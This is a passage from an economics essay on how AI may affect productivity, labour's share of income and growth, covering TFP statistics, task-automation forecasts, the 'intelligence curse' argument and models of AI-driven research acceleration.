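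Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT step "heroic", and in January they called it the key weak link in their results. They used Google's Gemini as a check, and plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

Jones and Tonetti's qualitative argument is better supported than the percentage. They cite Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller, who measured improvements in machines from the falling price of equipment, without relying on a chatbot. Caunedo and Keller found that these improvements were the main reason workers left agriculture and explained about a third of the movement of workers into services. These findings support the idea that machines improved quickly and took over work, but they don't establish what share of TFP growth resulted.

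The historical record may also be a poor guide to AI. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can learn many different tasks. Earlier machines usually took over one task at a time, with a new invention needed for each. If AI changes that, x could rise well above its historical rate. Later official figures should show whether this is happening.

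### American productivity since 1987

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimates for 2025 in March 2026, in *Total Factor Productivity – 2025*. They cover private businesses other than farms.

| Growth, percent a year | 1987–2025 | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

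Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the previous twelve years, but more slowly than in 2000–07, before generative AI was available. TFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, while businesses were rapidly adopting AI tools. A single year is weak evidence of a trend, and the 2025 estimates are preliminary. The Bureau had data on only six broad types of capital for that year, compared with the usual 90.

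Output per hour grew 2.2 percent in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital deepening 0.9, and labour composition 0.4 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Labour composition is the Bureau's estimate of the effect of a more educated and experienced workforce. More than half of the growth came from measured increases in capital and skill.

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the actual increase during the quarter was about 0.9 percent. Over the full year to that quarter, output per hour grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.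 That is close to the average since 1987, and implies an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent in the previous three quarters.

### Whether AI shows up yet

The information sector is a small part of the economy that includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The post suggests that this could be an early effect of AI.

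The sector's output per worker had already grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest increase is only about 6 points above that average. If the sector produces about 5 percent of GDP, those 6 points would add roughly 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy. These productivity figures also measure output per worker rather than TFP, so they would rise if companies installed more servers for each employee.

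Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's contribution to overall productivity growth appears small so far. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the improvement began before generative AI was widely used. Although adoption is growing quickly, most firms still use AI only lightly or not at all.

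Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not include the strong third quarter. They expect AI's eventual effect to be large and lasting, because it is spreading widely, still improving and leading to further inventions. Their finding is about how much AI had raised productivity by mid-2026, when firms had had only three and a half years since ChatGPT's release to reorganise their work around it.

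### Building data centres and using them

AI has already had a clear effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in spending on data centres and their chips. This spending can raise GDP well before it raises productive capacity.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in one year, with $4 billion going to American builders and suppliers and $6 billion to imported chips. Statisticians count all $10 billion as investment but subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion that year, before the data centre has opened. The next year, construction spending has ended and the data centre sells computing services that add $3 billion to GDP. The project's contribution to GDP therefore falls from $4 billion to $3 billion in the year it starts adding to capacity.

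Construction at a constant pace, like oil extraction at a constant rate, keeps GDP higher without making it grow. But the computing capacity keeps accumulating until old chips wear out or become obsolete as fast as companies install new ones.

A data centre counts as capital in growth accounts, like the carmaker's robots, so TFP rises only if the businesses that use it gain more from it than they pay for it. Measured TFP could be lower for a while if statisticians add half-built data centres to the capital stock before they produce anything.

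Rising prices also make spending a poor guide to capacity. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, so part of the extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more chips.

The boom was still hard to see in the country's total capital by 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that capital input grew by 2.7 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. Computers and other information-processing equipment contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the growth in 2024, less than in 2023, while software and research contributed far more.

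## Whether AI is a resource, a form of capital or a technology

The chips in a data centre are capital, but economists would classify other parts of an AI system differently. These include algorithms, which are methods for building and running a model, and trained weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns from data and uses to produce its answers. The system also needs data and a lot of electricity.

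The table applies the four marks that separate an oil field from a better process to each of these parts.

| Part | Found or created | Can many people use it at once? | What ends its usefulness | How an owner keeps others out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Created | Yes | Better algorithms | Secrecy, until others work them out |
| Trained weights | Created | Yes | Better models | Secrecy, unless the developer publishes them |
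| Chips and data centres | Created | No | Wear and newer chips | Possession |
| Fuel, land and metals | Found | No | Fuel burns up, but land lasts | Property rights |
| Data | Partly each | Yes | Going out of date | Secrecy and contracts |

Trained weights closely resemble the blueprint in Romer's disk-drive factory. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file that its owner can copy to another data centre for almost nothing. Each chip, however, can produce only so many answers at once, so serving twice as many customers takes roughly twice as many chips, just as making twice as many disk drives took a second plant.

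Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI is several things at once, including capital, a general-purpose technology and "synthetic labour" that does work people used to do. Growth accountants would still record that work under capital, because they count only people's working hours as labour.

AI chips go out of date quickly. Nvidia's H100 led a surge in computing capacity in 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. Within about two years, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had largely displaced it in sales (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). An old chip still works, but its owner has to compete with companies that can do the same job more cheaply on a new one.

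Electricity is a product, and its natural inputs are the gas, wind sites and land that power companies use to make it. The chips in Epoch AI's sales data would draw more than 10 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment, which is about twice New York City's average consumption. Running them all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. In a country's growth accounts, this electricity enters the natural resource term only through the resource rent on the gas or the sites.

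### Data and the 2025 national accounts

Data is the hardest part to classify. Many companies can train models on the same text, and training doesn't use it up. But people wrote much of the text on the web for other reasons before AI companies began collecting it, so for the companies it was rather like a mineral deposit they came across. A hospital's scans are different because the hospital paid to make them and can refuse to share them.

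The 2025 System of National Accounts treats data as something people produce. If a business uses data for more than a year, statisticians record it as an asset worth what it cost to collect, store and organise. The 2008 edition left most of those costs out of investment. The facts behind the data, such as the weather described in a weather record, still have no value in the accounts. The new edition also lists AI separately, as a type of computer software.

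Valuing software at cost affects whether statisticians attribute progress to capital or to total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model this year and $2 billion next year on one that does the same work with a third of the computing. Unless statisticians adjust for the improvement, they record two equal investments, and the benefit of the better model appears as TFP growth. If they adjust, they record a larger second investment and attribute more of the benefit to capital.

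### Growth in computing capacity and efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These sales add to the total stock of AI computing power, which tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and 84 percent is less than two years old. Sustained growth in capacity requires sales to keep rising. If sales levelled off and chips lasted five years, total capacity would roughly triple over the next four years and then stop growing. In that respect, chips have a level effect, like any other capital.

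Efficiency has grown at a similar pace. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the cost of running AI models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper uses the cost of a whole test because some newer models cost less per word but produce many more words. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

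Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from sellers accepting smaller profits. To remove the effect of smaller profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable chips can run such a model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a threefold annual improvement from better algorithms, a broad category that also includes better training data.

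Suppose an AI company's only input is chips, its computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, and its efficiency grows threefold. It can then do 7.8 times as much work. Using logarithms, so that the two contributions add up, growth accounting would attribute a little under half of this growth to capital and the rest to TFP.

The division of growth between capital and efficiency depends on how accountants measure a chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold. The difference came largely from newer chips that suit this work better. An accountant who used the second figure for the company above would attribute about three-quarters of the growth to capital and find that efficiency had risen only 1.7-fold.

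The efficiency estimate is also much less certain than the count of chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. In Gundlach and colleagues' own results, the price of a given score on a science test fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

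### A windfall of intelligence

It is doubtful that intelligence comes in quantities, like barrels of oil, as the phrase "a windfall of intelligence" suggests. Tadepalli points out that in standard growth models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and it is no more plausible for copies of a weak model. A country with a huge supply of mediocre AI could still be unable to do what a better model can.

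Whether AI is a windfall depends on the country. It is not one for the United States, because American companies paid for the research and are still paying. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

For a country that buys AI from abroad, a fall in the price of AI improves the terms of trade. Suppose its firms spend $10 million a year on AI services. If the price of the same quality falls five- to tenfold in a year, the same services then cost $1 million to $2 million, and the country can spend the rest on other imports. This raises real income but, as Kehoe and Ruhl showed, has almost no direct effect on measured GDP or TFP.

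The statistics could still show a productivity gain by mistake. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the service becomes far better, statisticians may record the same quantity of imports. Any extra output the better service makes possible would then look like the buyers' own technical progress.

The gain is also smaller for firms that always need the best model. Although the price of older AI has fallen sharply, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. On the science test, about half of the improvement over time coincided with higher spending.

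An open-weight model is a more durable gain for a country than a cheap import, because the developer can't take back the weights once somebody has downloaded them, and everyone in the country can use copies. The closest historical parallel is probably the potato, which also spread by copying but needed suitable soil, just as an open-weight model needs chips and electricity. A firm that uses a foreign model over the internet is more like an oil importer, because the seller or either government can cut off its supply.

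### The intelligence curse

AI differs from oil on the first three criteria, except in the fuel and land it uses. The case for comparing the two rests mostly on the fourth criterion, the owner's ability to exclude others and collect rent.

In their argument about an "intelligence curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI that could replace human workers would have more in common with coal or oil than with the steam engine or the computer. Each premise in their argument depends on the one before it.

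The first premise is that AI and robots will eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Employers would then have no reason to hire anyone, and workers could no longer earn a living from their labour.

The second is that the income will go to a small group. Advanced AI requires an immense amount of capital, so Drago and Laine expect it to go to AI developers, the states where they are based, and the owners of chips, robots, land and energy.

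The third concerns incentives. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. Firms pay good wages because they need workers. If governments and firms got their revenue from AI, neither would gain much by investing in people. Drago and Laine compare this situation to that of states that live on oil rents.

They think the curse would be harder to escape than the oil curse. An oil state knows that its wells will run dry, so it has a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. AI would not run out. It could also do the work of police and soldiers, which would make it harder for people to force concessions by threatening revolt.

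The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers of oil states who faced a credible threat of revolt shared more of the money. They compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. If AI removed the threat of revolt, future rulers might have less reason to share the money as Oman's did.

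### Whether AI would earn rent as oil does

The owner of an oil field with low extraction costs earns rent year after year because nobody can make another field like it. When chips are scarce, their owners also earn more than the chips cost, but these high earnings encourage manufacturers to produce more. The economist Alfred Marshall called this kind of temporary income a quasi-rent.

Chip owners may be earning quasi-rents now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If chip production catches up, these earnings should shrink. Rent would then go to the owners of inputs that stayed scarce, perhaps sites with cheap power.

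Competition could do the same to the income from trained models. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to *The Epoch Brief*. A developer with a four-month lead can charge a high price for its newest model only briefly. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models already offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

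There is also evidence of concentration. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who used AI used open models, although services popular with heavy users showed large recent gains.

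Five large companies can hold a high share of computing power and still compete fiercely with one another, so their share doesn't show that they earn high rents. Large revenue doesn't show it either, because a company that takes in $10 billion and spends $10 billion on chips, power and research earns no rent.

These objections weaken the second premise, but much of the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if competition removed all rent and machine owners earned only an ordinary return, nearly all income would go to them if machines did all the work. Consumers would benefit from low prices, but people with no wages or savings still couldn't buy much. The first premise therefore matters most. Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is mildly reassuring here, since workers kept more than half of the income as long as the tasks left to them were weak links. That protection would disappear if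 AI could do those tasks too.

Governments could also redistribute the income, whoever receives it first. Suppose a country's output is $100 billion, of which workers receive $53 billion and pay 30 percent in tax, while owners receive $47 billion and pay 20 percent. The government collects $25.3 billion. If AI doubled output but cut workers' share to 10 percent, the government would collect $42 billion at the same tax rates.

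The government in this example could afford more schools and pensions. But wages supply only about 14 percent of its revenue, down from 63 percent at the start, and this is the change in incentives that Drago and Laine worry about. Their opponents can answer that governments in democracies need votes as well as taxes. Public ownership, as with Norway's oil fund, is another possible answer. Drago and Laine agree that good institutions can break the curse, but they doubt that many countries have institutions as good as Norway's were before it found oil.

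Taxes are a weaker solution for countries without AI companies. If a Kenyan firm replaces its accountants with an AI service from California, Kenya loses the income tax on their wages, while much of the profit arises in the United States. Kenya could tax the firm's purchases, or its higher profits if the service saves it money, but Kenya would need an agreement with other governments to tax the developer's worldwide profit.

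The comparison with oil is uncertain because economists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Smith found that schooling and infant survival improved in new resource producers, which is not what the third premise would imply. But these gains are a poor guide to an economy that doesn't need workers, since even the richest oil states have needed people to build, teach, nurse and keep order. How much harm oil did is therefore weak evidence for or against Drago and Laine's reasoning about incentives.

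### The falling labour share

Labour's share of income is falling, as would be expected if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the official figure for American nonfarm businesses, from a series that begins in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 58 percent for 2023 comes from a different set of accounts, so the gap between it and 52.8 percent does not measure a three-year fall.

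In the third quarter, pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, a broader measure that covers the whole economy, including government. If the pattern holds, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This share is lower than the Bureau's partly because it leaves out self-employed people's earnings from their own work, which the Bureau tries to include.

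Most of the decline in labour's share came before AI could have caused it. In Phillips's chart, the share has been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT's release. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline came from weaker unions, foreign competition, earlier automation or changes in how business owners report their income.

Nordqvist (2026) notes in *U.S. nonfarm business productivity rises* that the output workers don't receive covers interest, some taxes and depreciation (the cost of capital wearing out) as well as owners' profit. Depreciation matters more as businesses buy more short-lived chips. Suppose workers receive $53 of every $100 of output and $15 goes to replacing worn-out capital. Workers then receive 62.4 percent of the $85 left after replacement. If replacement costs rise to $17 and workers receive $52, their share of total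 output falls, but their share of the remaining $83 rises to 62.7 percent.

Government revenue would be a more direct test of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of oil states. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

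## How much automating existing tasks can add to output

If AI takes over work that people do now, an economy can produce more with the same workers and machines. Most forecasts of this gain start from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a cost saving on some tasks raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the percentage saved multiplied by those tasks' share of output.

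Suppose an economy spends 1 percent of its output on call centres, and AI cuts the cost of handling calls by 20 percent. The centres can then handle the same calls with a fifth less labour and equipment. The freed inputs cost 0.2 percent of output, and if their cost reflects what they can produce elsewhere, they will add about that much in other industries. Output rises by about 0.2 percent with no extra inputs, so TFP rises by the same amount.

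When savings are small, this method works no matter how easily one task can replace another. Haskel and Corrado call it "task accounting". Most of the forecasts they discuss use it, yet those forecasts of AI's effect on growth in output per worker range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year over the next decade.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Daron Acemoglu made the lowest of these forecasts in a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large. The table applies both calculations to $100 of output.

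| Step | Acemoglu | What is left | Aghion and Bunel | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9 percent | $19.90 | 60 percent | $60.00 |
| Exposed tasks where using AI pays | 23 percent | $4.58 | 50 percent | $30.00 |
| Labour's share of their cost | 57 percent | $2.61 | 57 percent | $17.10 |
| Labour cost that AI saves | 27 percent | $0.70 | 40 percent | $6.84 |

Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain is therefore 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's is 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. For comparison, American TFP has grown by about 0.9 percent a year since 1987.

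The largest disagreement is over exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that rated whether AI could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rated the abilities people need for their work, and they assume that its share of exposed tasks is close to the exposed share of GDP.

The second input in both forecasts comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would save money by using AI in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Keeping that figure for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent.

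The estimates of cost savings came from early trials of AI, which raised the productivity of customer service workers by 14 percent in the first month and about 25 percent later, of analysts by 40 percent, and of programmers by 56 percent. Acemoglu averaged the 14 and 40 percent figures, leaving out the programmers because their trial tested too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel included the programmers and used the 25 percent figure for customer service. Treating productivity gains as cost savings slightly overstates the savings, since a worker who handles 25 percent more calls an hour costs only 20 percent less per call.

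Aghion and Bunel found that using the lowest plausible value for every input gives 0.07 percentage points of added growth a year, while using the highest gives 1.24. The range is so wide that the central estimate depends mostly on which studies a forecaster trusts.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual growth in output per worker or hour rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom of 1996–2007. Both times, growth later fell below its original rate. The comparison is rough because much else happened in those years, but they also expect AI's boost to end once the whole economy has adopted it, which would make it a level effect. Their estimate could be too low because it leaves out any effect of AI on research, or too high because it leaves out the possibility that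 a few dominant AI companies will hold back competitors.

### What evidence from 2025 and 2026 changed

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula with newer data. The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, and some of the data are about how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Exposure now looks higher than Acemoglu assumed. By late 2025 people were already using Claude substantially for tasks that make up about 14 percent of the economy's work, even counting use that only assists a worker as half. Acemoglu's estimate for everything AI could usefully do was 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI will eventually be able to affect all cognitive work, which accounts for 62 percent of American employment, a share close to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

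AI adoption has also grown. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. A firm that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues assume, based on judgement, that by mid-2026 AI was involved in a tenth of the work it could affect. The price of AI of a given quality has fallen five- to tenfold a year, much faster than the 22 percent annual fall in computing prices that Aghion and Bunel assumed. Computing costs are therefore a weaker reason to expect low adoption than they were in 2024, although the most advanced models have become more expensive to run.

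Savings per task have changed least. Korinek and colleagues start from savings of 26 to 36 percent, based on trials and on firms that use AI heavily. They do not rely on an estimate from conversations with Claude, which implies savings of about 80 percent.

These inputs give a rough estimate of how much AI had raised TFP by mid-2026. A tenth of 14 percent is 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Multiplying that by labour's 60 percent share of income and by the saving gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent. This is about 30 to 45 percent of the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade, but it is too small to stand out in official statistics because TFP growth can change by more than that from one year to the next.

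Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for 2030. The gains below are relative to an economy without AI. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the scenarios' TFP figures with the two earlier forecasts.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, percent | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work done with AI, percent | 20 | 40 | 60 |
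| Fall in the cost of that work, percent | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Total gain in TFP, percent | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Total gain in GDP, percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32 |

GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses also buy more capital to do the automated work. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the economy's work by 2030, close to the share Acemoglu expected after ten years. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. The OECD study *Miracle or Myth*, which allows for links between industries, estimated a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, around the level of the substantial scenario.

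The forecasts differ mainly because they use different inputs, not because Hulten's theorem is only an approximation. Even in the extreme scenario, the theorem's simple multiplication, with the fall in costs measured in logarithms, gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent from the full model.

Faster AI progress would also leave the size of the effect on output uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

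### When a group of tasks becomes free

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for very large cost savings, because a task's share of spending changes as it gets cheaper. For the same reason, coal's small share of British income was a poor guide to what Britain would have been like without coal. The extreme case, in which some tasks become free, helps show what highly capable AI might do.

Take the task model's formula for combining tasks, and measure output so that it equals one at the start. Call the share of output that goes to the affected tasks s. If the economy completes x times as much of those tasks and the same amount of everything else, output becomes

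Y = [s·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, the first term shrinks towards zero as x grows. If the tasks become free and people use as much of them as they like, only the second term remains:

Y = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this is simply 1/(1−s).

| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
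| 2 percent | 0.9 percent more output | 2 percent more | 5 percent more |
| 50 percent | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 215 times |

Jones uses software as an example. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so an infinite supply would make the country only about 2 percent richer. People would still need houses, meals and surgery.

That answer fits an elasticity of 0.5. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 percent. Another of Jones's calculations seems to use an even lower value. He finds that replacing all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the calculation. The formula gives 19 percent when the elasticity is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

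The same elasticity therefore gives very different forecasts for software and for cognitive work. Making software free would add little to output because software is a small part of the economy. By the same reasoning, the gain would be enormous if AI could do most of what people now do for pay.

### A level effect that looks like faster growth

Making half of all tasks free would double output, which takes the American economy about 35 years at 2 percent annual growth. This would be a one-time increase in the level of output, not a lasting increase in its growth rate.

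If the doubling took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. Over thirty years it would add about 2.3 points, so an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year would grow by more than 4 percent. A tenfold gain spread over fifty years would add 4.7 points. Growth would eventually return to 2 percent, but income would remain two or ten times as high as it would have been otherwise.

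Suppose the free share of tasks rises by the same amount each year until it reaches 50 percent after thirty years, then stops rising. With σ at 0.5, this adds 1.7 percent to output in the first year and 3.3 percent in the last, because each newly free task is a larger fraction of the work that remains. The extra growth would then stop when it was at its fastest. In year twenty, it would be hard to tell from the statistics that the faster growth was temporary, and forecasters who extended the trend would be badly wrong.

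Even if automation has only a level effect on output, that effect could be large and take a long time to complete.

### What happens to the freed workers

The formula assumes that people whose tasks are automated produce nothing afterwards. This is too pessimistic over the long run, since most of them would look for other work.

If all the freed labour and capital moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would get 1/(1−s) times as many inputs as before. Output would rise by that factor again, giving a total of

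Y = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive the same exponent for the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5, making software free would raise output by 4 percent instead of 2 percent. Making half of all tasks free would multiply output by four, and making 90 percent free would multiply it by a hundred.

Moving displaced workers to other tasks matters most when tasks are poor substitutes. Even with σ close to zero, freeing half of the economy's inputs doubles output, because twice as many people can work on the remaining tasks. A gain of only 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour would therefore require most displaced workers to be of little use elsewhere.

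Some of them might be, at least for a while. Korinek and colleagues report that unemployed American managers and professionals who find a new job take one outside the cognitive occupations 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. An accountant can retrain as an electrician, but that takes years, and electricians also need tools and vans. The first formula is probably the better guide to the early years and the second to later decades.

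### New products and a growing share

Both formulas assume a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by treating many inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also point out that in a model where every task is essential, adding a task can reduce output.

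That is an awkward feature of the model, because people are free to ignore a new product they don't want. Bayesian Investor also objects to the fixed list. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new goods made from new tasks, but found that this made the model much more complicated while giving many of the same predictions.

Korinek and colleagues cite research that found roughly one new task for people for each automated one in the United States between 1947 and 1987, and about half as many between 1987 and 2017. In their model, new tasks mainly keep income going to workers and add no separate gain from variety, so the model would leave out the benefit of a new kind of product.

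The affected share of the economy can also keep growing. Software is 2 percent of GDP, but if AI makes bookkeeping, design and legal advice as cheap to copy as software, that share will be much larger. Suppose a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes free each year. With σ at 0.5 and no movement of workers, output then grows by about that fraction each year. Like a long series of inventions, a long series of level effects can sustain growth, in this case until the tasks run out.

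However, firms were automating tasks long before AI, and past growth of 2 percent already includes the benefit. AI speeds up growth only if it automates tasks faster than earlier machines did, makes them much cheaper once automated, or does work that those machines could not.

### How far the weak links bind

The results depend heavily on σ, and nobody knows it precisely. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and report other estimates both below and above one. At one or above, the formulas no longer apply, because an unlimited amount of any one task would make output unlimited. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen, which is good evidence against such a high value. But this evidence comes from a small part of the economy, and substitution could be easier or harder when half of all work is nearly free.

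The elasticity also depends on how finely economists divide the work. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 even between separate cases of the same task, so they treat a contract reviewed by AI as a poor substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer. That elasticity seems too low for routine contracts, and it makes the gains in their scenarios smaller.

Weak links may also get stronger. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that inventors have the most to gain from improving whatever is holding back production, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks. AI could also help people do the bottleneck tasks, for example by helping a nurse choose the right treatment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

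Conversable Economist points out that even if AI could do all human work, it couldn't create more land or natural resources. Natural capital earns about 5 percent of income in developed countries. If everything else became free, the first formula would apply without the correction for freed workers, because workers and machines can't be turned into land. Output would then be 20 times as high with σ at 0.5, but only 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3.

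## Whether automating research would make growth accelerate

Making tasks cheap or free raises output once if the pace of invention stays the same. AI could also change that pace by doing research itself. In the idea production function, more researchers make knowledge grow faster, and an AI company can add researchers by running more copies of a model.

Those researchers might then build better AI, which would do research even faster. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

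### The condition for acceleration

Consider AI software alone. Let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on improving it. If the number of chips is fixed and A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate of A, which was θ·R^λ·A^(φ−1), becomes proportional to

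A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, which happens when

λ/(1−φ) > 1

The ratio on the left is the return to research, which is how many times efficiency (A) eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. With a return of 1.5, one doubling of effort leads to 1.5 doublings of efficiency, which add 1.5 doublings of effort to the next round. With a return of 0.5, each round is half as large as the one before.

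The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year. In both columns φ is 0.5, while λ is 0.75 on the left and 0.25 on the right.

| Doubling of efficiency | Return of 1.5 | Return of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 14 months |
| Third | 8 months | 17 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 57 months |

With a return of 1.5, the time per doubling of efficiency shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. No software can be infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop applying before then. With a return of 0.5, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

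### Estimates for software

If growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate this return at 0.32 for the whole American economy, which is far too low for growth to accelerate by this route.

AI software may be different. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which implies a return above one. If so, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, without additional chips.

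However, counting researchers leaves out the computing power they need to test which of their ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

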